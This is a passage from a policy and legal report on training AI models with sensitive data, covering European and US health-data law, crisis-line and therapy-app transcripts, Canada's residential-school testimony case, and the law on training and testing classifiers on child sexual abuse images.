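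The judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but they seem to be heading in a similar direction. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, covers a Court of Appeal ruling about the retailer DSG, in which the court assessed identifiability from the controller's position. ICO guidance also treats anonymising personal data as processing. A health service therefore cannot avoid data protection law by removing names first, because it must justify removing them.

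A case from Australia shows that de-identification can succeed. I-MED, the country's largest radiology company, gave patients' scans to Annalise.ai, a company it partly owned, which used them to train software that reads chest X-rays. The patients had not consented. After the news site Crikey reported this in 2024, the Australian privacy regulator made inquiries. It closed them in mid-2025, satisfied that the scans and reports were no longer personal information. I-MED had removed or scrambled identifiers, shifted dates and blacked out text around the edges of the images, and its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from re-identifying anyone. The process had missed a small number of identifiable items, which the companies had dealt with.

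This was a preliminary inquiry, not a formal ruling, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a project like Foresight. Few people could recognise a neighbour from an image of her ribs, but a life history is much more distinctive, and shifting its dates gives only limited protection. Foresight learns from the spacing of events, so developers would have to move all of one patient's dates by the same number of days, and the gaps between her children's births would stay the same. If the dataset contained 500,000 mothers of three, and each gap could be any of 1,000 lengths, about 60% of the mothers would have a pair of gaps that no other mother had.

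### American hospitals and the list of 18 identifiers

The answer is much clearer for American hospitals. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) stops protecting a record once the hospital has de-identified it by one of two methods. The first, called safe harbor, requires the hospital to delete 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, all dates more precise than a year and most location details smaller than a state. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. The second requires a statistical expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

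Once the identifiers are removed, HIPAA no longer restricts what the hospital does with the records. The hospital can train a model on them or sell them to someone else who wants to, so nothing equivalent to purpose limitation applies.

Safe harbor would protect the mother of three fairly well, since it would reduce her children's birth dates to years. It works less well on free text. A note about Ruth with every listed identifier removed could still mention that her partner coaches the local swimming team and grabbed her after his brother's wedding. The hospital would breach the rule only if it actually knew that such details could identify her, and a hospital that processes a million notes by computer knows very little about what each one says.

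In *Dinerstein v Google*, Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient at the University of Chicago's medical centre in 2015, challenged this sort of sharing. The centre had given Google several years of patients' records for research on predicting medical events. It had removed names and tried to strip identifying details from the doctors' notes, but it had left in the dates of treatment. Dinerstein argued that Google could work out who he was by comparing those dates with his phone's location data.

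The argument was clever, and unusually plausible against Google. But the contract prohibited Google from identifying patients, and Dinerstein did not allege that it had tried. In July 2023 a federal appeals court held that he lacked standing to sue because he had suffered no concrete harm. HIPAA didn't help him because it doesn't let patients sue. A European patient in his position could at least have complained to a regulator without showing harm.

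### The European Health Data Space

The EU will make sharing medical records compulsory and control it closely. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, entered into force in March 2025. Its rules on secondary use, meaning use for something other than a patient's care, apply to most records from 26 March 2029 and to some types of data, such as genetic data, two years later.

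Each country will have a health data access body, a public body to which developers apply for permits. If it grants a permit, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The permitted purposes expressly include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, if this is part of health-related research meant to benefit patients, professionals or health services. The regulation also gives the hospital a legal basis for sharing, so it won't have to make the arguments about Article 9 of the GDPR that it needs today. The developer must still show its own legal basis.

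Anonymous data are the default. A developer who wants pseudonymised data has to explain why anonymous data would not be enough, must work in a secure environment, and may take out only results that cannot be used to identify a patient. Trying to re-identify people is prohibited.

The regulation also prohibits anyone, whatever their reasons, from using the data to make decisions that harm people, set insurance premiums or refuse cover, decide on job offers, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. The insurer that wanted to score applicants with Ruth's emergency note would therefore not be allowed to, while a hospital's violence classifier would qualify fairly easily.

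| | European Health Data Space | HIPAA safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public body | The hospital |
| Form of the data | Anonymous, or pseudonymised if the developer justifies it | Without 18 types of identifier |
| Purposes | Permitted and prohibited lists | Any |
| Where developers work | Secure environment | Anywhere the contract allows |
| Patient's choice | Opt-out | None |

Patients may opt out at any time without giving reasons and may change their minds later. For Ruth, one weakness is that opting out does not affect permits the access body had already granted, which can last ten years. Another is that countries may override the opt-out for some important public purposes, such as protecting the population from serious health threats, when a public body cannot get the data any other way. A company training a commercial product could not use that exception on its own behalf.

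The regulation does not require countries to let patients withhold only some of their records. Someone who is happy to share her asthma records but not her rape examination may have to share both or neither. This seems an avoidable flaw, because letting patients choose which records to share would give researchers more data and patients more control.

### Medical confidentiality as a human right

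In Europe, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, underlies all these statutes. In 1997, the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, decided two cases about using medical records for a purpose other than treatment.

In *Z v Finland*, prosecutors accused a man of attempted manslaughter for exposing women to HIV during sexual assaults. They needed to establish when he had learned he was infected. Police seized the medical records of his wife, Z, who also had HIV, and a court made her doctors testify. The Finnish courts ordered that the file stay confidential for only ten years, and the appeal judgment revealed her name and her infection.

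The Court accepted the seizure and the testimony because the crimes were serious and the investigators had good reason to want the evidence. But it found that making the file public after ten years would violate Z's rights, and that publishing her identity and diagnosis already had. A hospital record can therefore lawfully become evidence in someone else's trial without becoming available for every later use.

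In *M.S. v Sweden*, by contrast, the Court found no violation. A nursery worker claimed compensation for a back injury, and a clinic sent her records, including details of an abortion, to the social insurance office without asking her. The Court agreed that this was a new purpose and an interference with her private life, but accepted it because the office had to check whether her claim was genuine and its staff had their own duty of confidentiality.

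Both cases depended on why the authorities needed one particular woman's file. That reasoning is hard to apply to training, because a developer needs the collection rather than any particular file. Foresight, for example, would have been just as good without any one patient's record. The Court would presumably have to ask whether the scheme as a whole was necessary, and whether its safeguards were good enough for the people with the most to lose. *M.S.* would help a hospital that keeps everything inside a confidential system. *Z* would count against one that released a model from which strangers could recover patients' details, since that would be rather like making the file public.

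### Injury, abuse and sexual health

The general rules treat the record of a rape examination the same way as the record of a sprained ankle, because both are data concerning health. For a few kinds of record, these rules do not give enough protection.

The ICO recommends testing anonymity by asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone, and testers normally assume that this intruder has no prior knowledge. That assumption is wrong for the records of an abused woman, because the most likely intruder is the man who abused her, and he already knows a lot about her. Before anyone releases such records as anonymous, a tester should try to identify patients using what a former partner would know. Many datasets that pass the ordinary test would fail this one, and those that do should stay in a secure environment.

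Developers should also have to request these records specifically. A violence classifier needs codes for assault and domestic abuse, but a model of kidney disease probably doesn't. A project like Foresight takes in 40,000 types of event together, so nobody has to justify including any single one. Leaving these codes out may make a model's predictions worse for survivors, because abuse affects people's later health. A reviewer could let researchers measure the difference inside the secure environment, and allow the codes in the final model only if they improve predictions enough to justify their use.

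Sexual health clinics have a further claim to separate treatment. In England they have traditionally kept their records apart from other hospital records, and they don't normally write to a patient's GP unless the patient agrees, which is partly why people go to them. The context in which data were collected counts under the compatibility test, so a clinic that promised separation would find it hard to argue that its patients expected their records to end up in a national training set.

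A letter inviting Ruth to opt out of research on domestic violence would endanger her if her partner opened it, so notices should be general, or staff should raise the subject when she is alone. A parent normally decides whether to opt a young child out. That is sensible for nearly every family, but an abusive father could then decide whether researchers see the record of what he did. Hospitals that hold child protection files should let someone other than a parent suspected of abuse make that decision.

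## What rules protect therapy notes, crisis conversations and survivors' testimony?

Counsellors, crisis lines and compensation schemes persuade people to talk by promising confidentiality. Courts in some countries will enforce that promise, which adds some protection to what data protection law provides. So far, this has helped Canadian survivors of abuse, who had a negotiated settlement and lawyers to argue over it, much more than people who typed about their problems on a phone.

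### What a promise of confidence adds

In England, Canada and other common-law countries, a breach of confidence occurs when someone receives confidential information in circumstances that oblige them to keep it confidential, and then misuses it. This test comes largely from a 1969 English case about a moped engine, but it also fits counselling well. The same duty is the basis of the *Helpline confidentiality policy* of CALM, a British suicide prevention charity.

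Suppose Ruth's counselling charity gave her notes to a company building a chatbot. She and her counsellor had both understood that what she said about her drinking would stay private, and the charity then used it for something else. She would have a good claim for breach of confidence even if the charity managed to pass the GDPR's compatibility test. The duty of confidence may also continue after her death. An English tribunal has held that a doctor's duty survives the patient, whereas the GDPR protects only the living.

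A stronger public interest overrides confidentiality, for example when a counsellor learns that a child is in danger. Confidentiality may also not cover records that have been anonymised. In *Source Informatics* (1999), the English Court of Appeal let pharmacists sell anonymised details of prescriptions to a data company, because the sale did not threaten patients' privacy. A developer would certainly cite that case today, but the pharmacists sold little more than the names of drugs and of the doctors who prescribed them. An hour of someone talking about her marriage is much harder to anonymise.

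### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. In early 2022 it faced a public outcry over its dealings with Loris.ai, a company the charity's founder had started. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used anonymised crisis conversations to develop software that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat. Loris had said that its AI drew on nearly 200 million messages.

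*Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022), by a founding member of the charity's board, describes how the decision came about. The charity had to store messages so that one volunteer could take over from another. The board then approved using old conversations to train new volunteers and to improve the software that picks out the texters in most danger when there are too few volunteers. Later it let vetted researchers study the conversations. The founder then proposed selling training to companies. The board thought this would distract the charity, so it let the founder set up Loris as a separate business. The charity kept a significant share in Loris and gave it controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed.

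The board had refused every offer to buy the data outright, but taking shares in a company that will use the data is close to selling it. Some directors hoped that Loris would eventually help pay for the crisis line. In contrast, boyd says the vote in favour was because fewer people might need a crisis line at all if more learned to calm others down. With hindsight, boyd would have voted against.

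The earlier uses would probably have done well under the GDPR's compatibility test if it had applied. Someone who texts about suicide might accept that volunteers learn from the conversation, and software that sorts the queue helps the next person in the same position. Software for handling complaints about late parcels has almost no connection with helping people in crisis.

Public criticism ended the arrangement within days. *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (Crisis Text Line, 2022) said that the charity had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, later wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that the charity had required Loris to return or delete the data and had never made any money from the relationship. Neither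 statement mentions the models Loris had already trained.

### Accepting terms in a crisis

The charity's terms of service allowed this kind of use, and texters received a link to them. But boyd had always assumed that "no one in crisis reads lawyer-speak", and flatly denies that terms of service amount to consent.

Acceptance is evidence of agreement only if people who object are less likely to accept. A person who is thinking about killing herself will probably not open the link, and if she does, refusing means she gets no help, because Trujillo confirms that texters still have to consent to the privacy policy to use the service. If 99 out of 100 texters who don't mind the sharing accept the terms, and so do 99 out of 100 who would hate it, the charity learns nothing from their acceptance about what any of them thinks of Loris.

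A charity could reasonably decide not to ask texters for consent to data use when they first write, since a screen of questions could drive away someone who has only just found the courage to do so. For boyd, consent is one value among several, and the charity sometimes has to send emergency services to people who have not agreed to it. Improving the volunteers' training seemed obligatory to boyd, even without explicit consent. That argument is persuasive for the crisis line itself but much weaker when a company benefits, because nobody's life depends on the company getting the data immediately. The charity could have written to texters a month later to ask for their consent.

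Since 2022 Crisis Text Line has put a short summary at the top of its terms, and texters can have their records deleted by texting DELETE. These are improvements, but texters can't object to a use of their records that they don't know about.

The British crisis line Shout has mostly stopped relying on consent. According to its privacy notice (Shout, 2026), the service relied solely on texters' consent until November 2023. It now relies on legitimate interests and a provision of the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers confidential counselling and support. This is more honest than treating a text sent in desperation as a considered decision about data.

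Shout also trains an "AI texter" for its volunteers to practise on. It was trained on anonymised conversations to imitate real texters. This purpose is close to the original one, and it is better for volunteers to make their first mistakes with a computer than with a person. The notice cites legitimate interests as the legal basis for this work, but anonymising health data also needs an Article 9 exception. Shout could argue that training volunteers is part of providing confidential support, and that argument might well succeed.

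More depends on whether the conversations are really anonymous. Shout removes names, addresses, cities, workplaces, phone numbers and similar details, and does not let researchers see complete conversations. A telling detail about Ruth's partner might still survive, as it might in her medical notes. Shout deletes the identifiable record seven years after a texter's last contact, or sooner on request, but keeps the anonymised data indefinitely. If a texter asks for deletion, the anonymised version used to train the AI texter will probably remain.

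### BetterHelp and the psychotherapy-notes rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the online therapy company BetterHelp of promising to keep customers' health information private and then giving their email addresses and questionnaire data to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The case was not about AI training. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds to customers, though the Observer's *They thought they were doing good but it made people worse* calls the payment a fine. The FTC's final order of July 2023 also banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get express consent before disclosing such data to third parties for other purposes.

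The order would therefore be a serious obstacle if BetterHelp wanted to give transcripts to an outside AI developer, but much less of one if the company trained a model itself. The order also does not bind BetterHelp's competitors, and its reasoning is easy to avoid. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, but deception is usually easier to prove, and a company has not obviously deceived anyone if its privacy policy says it will develop products from therapy sessions.

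HIPAA, the American health privacy law, gives extra protection to "psychotherapy notes", which are a therapist's own notes on what was said in a session, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. Most uses require the patient's written authorisation. One exception lets a provider use the notes in its own training programmes, but these are programmes in which students learn to counsel under supervision. Diagnoses, treatment plans and summaries of progress don't count as psychotherapy notes, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

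This rule suits a therapist who keeps private notes in a notebook. On a messaging platform, the conversation itself is a written record that the platform stores for both sides to read, so it probably doesn't qualify as psychotherapy notes. A therapist's two private lines about Ruth's nightmares would then have stronger protection than everything Ruth wrote about them, and under HIPAA the company could strip the identifiers from her messages and train on them without asking her.

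### What Talkspace does with therapy sessions

Talkspace, which offers therapy by text, audio and video, openly treats its archive as an asset. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told investors it held 140 million messages and 8 billion words, according to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*. The company has used the data to help train a chatbot, Tee, which it launched in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that Tee was built on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes.

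Talkspace tells investors that the data are anonymised. It discloses in its privacy policy that it uses communications to develop new products, and Proof News found that the company lets residents of the European Union, but not Americans, opt out of certain processing. Americans can ask for their data to be deleted. In the policy, Talkspace advises people who are uncomfortable with its practices not to use the service.

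In 2022 Talkspace's chief legal officer assured three senators that data about treatment were "strictly used for therapeutic purposes". Cohen has since said that Tee, the company's mental health chatbot, is not therapy, which would make it harder for Talkspace to argue that the chatbot is a therapeutic purpose.

A better defence is that millions of people already confide in general chatbots, which nobody designed for that purpose, and a model that has learned from qualified therapists may respond to them more safely. Talkspace's *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* also describes a model that detects signs of suicide risk in therapy messages. Its score of about 0.83 on a standard measure means that, given one risky sentence and one harmless one, it would rank the risky one higher about 83% of the time. Its alerts could help a therapist who reads messages only once a day. But that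 benefit doesn't justify every other product the company might build from the same messages. Talkspace also hasn't shown that it needed the whole archive, rather than sessions from patients who had agreed, or invented dialogues.

When a therapy company keeps complete transcripts, a patient's opponents in a lawsuit may also be able to obtain them, whether or not they are used to train AI. Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, used Talkspace after losing her job late in pregnancy, and later sued her former employer for discrimination. Her therapist agreed to testify for her, and the employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her records, including her messages with the therapist. The judge eventually ruled for the employer. Traditional therapy would have left a few pages of notes. Talkspace has to store messages while treatment continues, but the prospect of training on them gives it a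 reason to keep them afterwards, which could help anyone suing a patient.

New York City, which pays Talkspace to treat teenagers, got better terms. A spokesman for its health department told Proof News that the agreement prohibits using the teenagers' data for anything except providing the service. Patients who sign up on their own can't insist on this kind of contractual purpose limitation, because they lack the bargaining power of a city that brings thousands of patients.

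### Residential-school survivors and the promise of secrecy

The leading judgment on confidential testimony is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (P.G.) c. Fontaine* (2017), known in English as *Canada (Attorney General) v Fontaine*. From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools run by churches and funded by the government. Thousands suffered physical, emotional or sexual abuse there. A 2006 settlement created the Independent Assessment Process, which let survivors of the worst abuse claim compensation.

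Claimants had to describe the abuse in the first person, identify the abuser and often hand over medical, tax and school records. An adjudicator questioned them in private and awarded points for each proven act and for the resulting harm, on a scale from nightmares to psychosis. Lawyers for the Inuit claimants described a typical file as "a very dark and very partial biography". Everyone at a hearing signed a confidentiality agreement.

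As the process went on, its participants disagreed about whether to keep the files. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up under the same settlement to record the schools' history, wanted to preserve the files, and the federal government agreed. The chief adjudicator, the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) and many Catholic organisations wanted them destroyed after a waiting period. In 2014 an Ontario judge ordered the files destroyed after 15 years, except those of survivors who asked for theirs to be preserved. He relied on the terms of the settlement, an implied duty not to use documents from a legal dispute for other purposes, and breach of confidence.

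The Supreme Court upheld the order, mainly on the first ground. It accepted that survivors, churches and alleged abusers had all relied on the promise of secrecy, and that the process could not have worked without it. Canada's privacy statute could not replace that promise, because it protects personal information for only 20 years after a person's death and lets the government disclose it for research at any time. If the files had gone to an archive, private experiences would have been "conscripted to serve the cause of public education", which nobody had agreed to.

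A government guide to the application form had told claimants that federal privacy and archives law applied, and that the National Archives kept such information for 30 years. The Court gave the guide no weight because the guide itself stated that the settlement would prevail over it, and because its privacy section had apparently been copied from an older scheme. The ruling is encouraging for anyone who is promised confidentiality by a counsellor and then finds something different in the terms of service, but it doesn't establish that a spoken promise always overrides written terms. These survivors had a court-approved settlement, which the trial judge considered at least as important as a treaty.

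### The case for keeping the records

The archivists argue that the files belong to Canada's history as well as to the people in them. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the commission's records, told the Court that destruction would deprive future generations of knowledge they need for healing. It added that survivors had expressed their fears while the wounds were still raw, so nobody could yet know how valuable the files would be. One Ontario appeal judge dissented because he considered the files government records, and Law Times reports that he quoted the commission's view that reconciliation requires "knowledge, not destruction".

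The Court answered that it had to apply the parties' settlement. It noted that survivors had already given the commission more than 7,000 statements for the public record, and that others could still choose to preserve their files. It conceded that some claimants had died without having that choice, but thought that destroying files some people wanted kept was a "lesser injustice" than disclosing files most had expected to stay secret. *In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine*, a law review comment, accepts the loss to history but concludes that forcing survivors to share their accounts would be manifestly unjust.

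The archivists' case has become stronger since then, because very few survivors have preserved their records. Walker (2026), in *Feds launch new IAP notice program*, reports that only 109 of more than 38,000 had done so by late November. The remaining records are due to be destroyed on 19 September 2027. To protect confidentiality, officials had not written to survivors directly, apart from 34 letters to people living abroad. They relied on four months of advertising in 2019, packages for Indigenous communities and a website. The government is now starting a second, similar campaign.

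The uptake figure has two possible explanations: survivors may want the records destroyed, or they may not know that they have a choice. Kathleen Keating, who presided over more than 500 hearings, would expect the first. She told Windspeaker for its article *Survivors can choose keep or destroy residential school adjudication records* that everyone who spoke to her would want their records destroyed, though some might have changed their minds since. Both explanations probably apply to many people, and the figure can't separate them. A survey of survivors who know about the deadline would help. Without one, there is a good case for extending the deadline while someone informs survivors of their choice, since a court can still order destruction in 2029 but cannot reverse it. However, a temporary extension could become permanent, which would break the promise.

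### What destruction by default means for training

Under the *Fontaine* order, a survivor who does nothing is treated as having refused. The European Health Data Space and England's opt-out instead treat silence as agreement, and about one in 20 people in England has opted out. Most people never fill in the form, so the default determines what happens to nearly all the records. It should therefore match what people were told when they gave the information. Hospital patients have usually been told something vague about improving services, whereas these survivors were told that nobody else would see their stories.

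The Court's reasoning would make it very hard for a company or government department to justify training a model on the files. If letting historians read an account breaks the promise, letting contractors label it would probably break it too. Removing names would not solve the problem. One claimant told the court that her community was so small that people could identify her without her name. About a third of the claims involved abuse by another pupil, often someone from the same community. The former national chief Phil Fontaine warned that the descendants of both pupils would suffer if the names became public, even after a hundred years.

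A developer also could not train the model before the deadline and then let the originals be destroyed. The survivors had not agreed to that use, and a model that had memorised passages would preserve part of what the court had ordered destroyed.

The argument from history doesn't help developers much, because it depends on people being able to read the testimony. A classifier doesn't let a granddaughter read what happened to her grandmother, as an archive can.

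The few files that survivors have chosen to preserve are a harder case. The consent form described in the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation's *IAP/ADR Records* covers "history, public education and research", and a developer could argue that training a model is research. A survivor who signed was more likely thinking of a historian or a school class. The centre should ask her separately before it lets anyone train on her file, which would not take long with about a hundred such files.

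### Testimony that survivors meant to be heard

Some survivors speak because they want strangers to listen. The USC Shoah Foundation in Los Angeles holds more than 50,000 video interviews, most of them with Holocaust survivors who agreed to be recorded for education. They did not speak on condition of confidentiality, so *Fontaine* offers little help to anyone who objects to a new use of the interviews. The original purpose still matters, because a woman who described Auschwitz in 1996 to teach schoolchildren about it did not agree to let a company use her interview to train a chatbot to sound sadder.

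The foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony* is a good example of asking survivors first. They recorded answers to hundreds of questions for an interactive display, knowing what they were contributing to. When a visitor asks a question, software finds the recorded answer that fits best, so visitors hear only what the survivors said. A language model trained on the same interviews could answer more questions, but it would sometimes attribute invented memories to a real person. This is especially dangerous for Holocaust testimony because deniers would exploit every mistake.

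An archive that receives a request from a developer should therefore check what the interviewee signed. If the agreement allows "education", the archive should read that as covering tools that teach people about the events. A tool that uses the interviews only as a source of emotional speech needs a new agreement. Many interviewees have died and can't give one, and their families may disagree about what they would have wanted.

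### Collective control by Indigenous peoples

The *Fontaine* judgment treats each file as belonging to one survivor. The Ontario Court of Appeal had given survivors, "not Canada and not anyone else", control of their stories, and the Supreme Court agreed. Perry Bellegarde, then national chief of the Assembly of First Nations, welcomed the decision in similar terms.

First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in the late 1990s. They hold that a community should control information about itself in the way that a person controls information about herself. The international CARE principles for Indigenous data governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), published in 2019, make a similar claim. Neither set is a statute, but both respond to a gap in data protection law, which offers little protection when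 a model harms a whole community without identifying anyone in it, for example by learning to associate a First Nation's name with abuse.

Some First Nations leaders now want a collective decision about the residential-school files. Walker (2026) reports in *Resolution calls for AFN to reverse position in IAP court case* that Chief Rosanne Casimir has drafted a resolution asking the AFN to withdraw its earlier support for destruction and seek a delay. The resolution also asks for independent reviewers to search the testimony for information about children who died at the schools and where they are buried. Chiefs are due to consider it at an assembly from 6 to 10 December 2026, where it needs 60% of the vote. Walker is not a neutral observer, because she jointly leads a project to preserve the records and decide with survivors, families and communities how to manage them, according to the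 Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre.

The search for burial sites is the strongest reason anyone has given for opening the files, because families have waited decades for an answer that may be in them. Opening them would still break the promise to survivors who wanted nobody else to read their accounts. Having a small group of reviewers extract only names, dates and places would break that promise much less than an archive would, and it would not require training an AI model.

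A community's claim over testimony is more convincing as a power to refuse disclosure than as a power to disclose. A survivor's testimony may reveal things about her cousins and neighbours, so the community has a fair interest in setting conditions when she offers it to an AI developer. That interest doesn't entitle the community to offer her testimony when she has refused. A sensible rule would require both to agree before the testimony is used for training. Even then, a community council could block a survivor who wants to contribute, and in a small community the man who abused her may sit on that council. Survivors' own organisations might be better placed to decide.

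## How do images of abuse come to train models, and what does the law say?

Police, charities and technology companies deliberately train classifiers on seized images of child sexual abuse so that software can recognise new ones. The law allows this under tight conditions. Other developers collect abuse images by accident when they copy billions of pictures from the web. The law does not permit this, although no court appears to have held a developer liable for it yet.

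### What matching misses

Most detection of CSAM relies on hashes. A program converts an image file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that police have already confirmed as abuse. Identical files produce identical hashes, and some types of hash also match resized copies. Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025) point out in their literature review, *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, that agencies can search for known images this way without circulating the images themselves. This makes hash matching an unusually effective form of data minimisation.

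The UK Home Office runs the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of unique files from police investigations. Border officers can scan a phone for those files in about 15 seconds, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). If there is a match, the officer gets an alert but doesn't see the picture.

The scan recognises only what is already in the database. If a man filmed a child last week and has nothing older on his phone, the scan will find nothing. It therefore misses some of the children who need help most urgently because their abuse is still going on.

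### Training classifiers on seized images

A classifier can recognise new images, but developers have to train it on labelled examples of real abuse and on harmless pictures that look similar, such as family beach photos.

The Home Office announced in 2019 that it was adding an algorithm to its database to help officers grade images by severity. British police already graded such images because courts use the grades in sentencing, so the database contained the labels a classifier needs. Automated grading also spares staff some of the viewing, and Ballin and colleagues cite research on the trauma that police, forensic analysts and court staff suffer from repeated exposure.

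The best-known private classifier comes from Thorn, an American non-profit that supplies detection software to online platforms and investigators. Thorn says it trained the classifier partly on material reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting hotline. OpenAI released its own classifier on 16 November 2026, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it, and vetted organisations can use it for free, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

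How well these tools work matters legally, because a controller can't call the use of such images necessary if the resulting classifier works poorly. In 2022, the European Commission reported that Thorn's classifier could find 80% of the abuse images in a test set with 99.9% precision, meaning that 99.9% of the images it flagged were abuse. But precision depends on how common abuse images are in the test. If half the test images were abusive, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the harmless ones. On a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, a million images would include 100 abusive ones. With the same error rates, the classifier would find 80 of them and also flag about 800 harmless images, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

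OpenAI's figures are more useful because some of them come from images that users uploaded. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, which would make each flag roughly twice as likely to be correct. One early partner, fal, reported that reviewers had confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. These results come from the developer and its partners, and Ballin and colleagues complain that nobody independently verifies most companies' claims about such tools, even though policymakers rely on them.

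### Training without seeing the images

Most outside developers never see or hold the files. Ballin and colleagues call this arrangement "hands off", because the material stays in police custody, and "eyes off", because nobody outside the investigation views it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer writes a training program and tries it out on harmless pictures.
2. The police check the program and run it on their own computers, where they hold the labelled abuse images.
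3. The police send back error rates and, if they agree to release it, the trained model.

Researchers in Brazil used a similar method in 2022 to study a dataset held by the federal police. They supplied the analysis software, and officers ran it and returned summary statistics.

Eyes-off access has drawbacks. Developers usually learn a lot from looking at a model's mistakes, but here they can't see whether it has confused abuse with a bath, a medical photograph or a cartoon, so they have to ask an officer to look. Somebody also had to view every image to label it, so the arrangement reduces the number of viewers but doesn't eliminate them. The trained model may also leave police custody, which is safe only if nobody can recover images from it.

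Law enforcement agencies do sometimes give outside researchers access to their records, but Ballin and colleagues say this is rare and requires strict ethical review. Interpol, which coordinates police forces internationally, let a researcher from the children's charity ECPAT view material from its abuse database under supervision. Police have also given the Australian Institute of Criminology chat logs to analyse.

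### Who may lawfully hold abuse images?

In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph of a child, and courts treat copying an image file as making a photograph. The act gives a defence to people who needed to make the copy to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It also protects the intelligence services, and the *Online Safety Act 2023* extended this protection to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

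The crime-prevention defence isn't expressly limited to the police, so a company training a classifier could try to rely on it. But the company would have to prove that it needed the images, probably after its staff had been charged with a very serious offence, so a sensible lawyer would advise it to leave the files with the police. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, works under an agreement between police and prosecutors. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) describes it as one of the few organisations licensed to search for the material.

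EU law leaves more to each country. Directive 2011/93/EU requires member states to punish anyone who possesses CSAM "without right", but its preamble lets them exempt police work and material with a medical or scientific purpose. A university project could therefore be legal in one country and criminal in another. Since 2022, Europol's governing regulation has let the agency train algorithms on police data if it copies the data to an isolated system, gives only authorised officials access and deletes the copy when the project ends. This rule is much more specific than Norway's general permission for police to develop systems, but it doesn't cover companies.

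American federal law has no general exemption for research. Internet companies must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC (Michigan Public, 2026) and then keep the reported material for a year. The 2024 REPORT Act lets them keep it longer, but only to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. American law therefore imposes a purpose limit on this material, though not on de-identified medical records. Training a detector seems to fit the statute's wording, but training an image generator clearly does not. The rule favours large platforms, which receive many such images from their users. A start-up with no reports of its own has to work with NCMEC, the police or a company that already has a classifier.

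### The British law on testing

Developers also need to know whether their image generators can produce CSAM, because a model trained on filtered data may still be able to. In Britain, a tester who produces an illegal image may have committed a crime. Members of the House of Lords heard that this risk was holding back safety testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) gives the government's view that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail if they can't test them.

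The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. It lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences involving CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images. The testers may investigate whether a system was built or adapted to create such material, and whether people could use it to do so. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and create offences for breaches. They could authorise AI developers as well as charities such as the IWF, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

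The act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's document collection *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The sections on testing took effect on 29 June, but they only create a power to make regulations. Both houses of Parliament have to approve these regulations in draft, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains. Ministers do not appear to have made any by early December 2026, and nobody can use the new defence until they do.

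The NSPCC, a children's charity, argued that testing should be compulsory, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The charity has a point, since the companies most likely to volunteer are probably the ones that already take the problem seriously.

The defence is for testing, so it wouldn't obviously cover a company that wanted to train a classifier on real abuse images, or on the images that its tests produced. The act allows activities "in connection with" testing, and a lawyer could argue that improving a filter after a failed test is one of them. Ministers should make clear in the regulations whether that is allowed.

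The same act will make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a system for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It is aimed at people who deliberately adapt models, sometimes by training them on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. According to the factsheet, the IWF found a web page linking to adapted models of 128 named victims. The offence will not apply to a developer who trained a general image model on scraped data without realising that the data included CSAM, because that developer did not build the model to create abuse images.

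### Abuse images in scraped data

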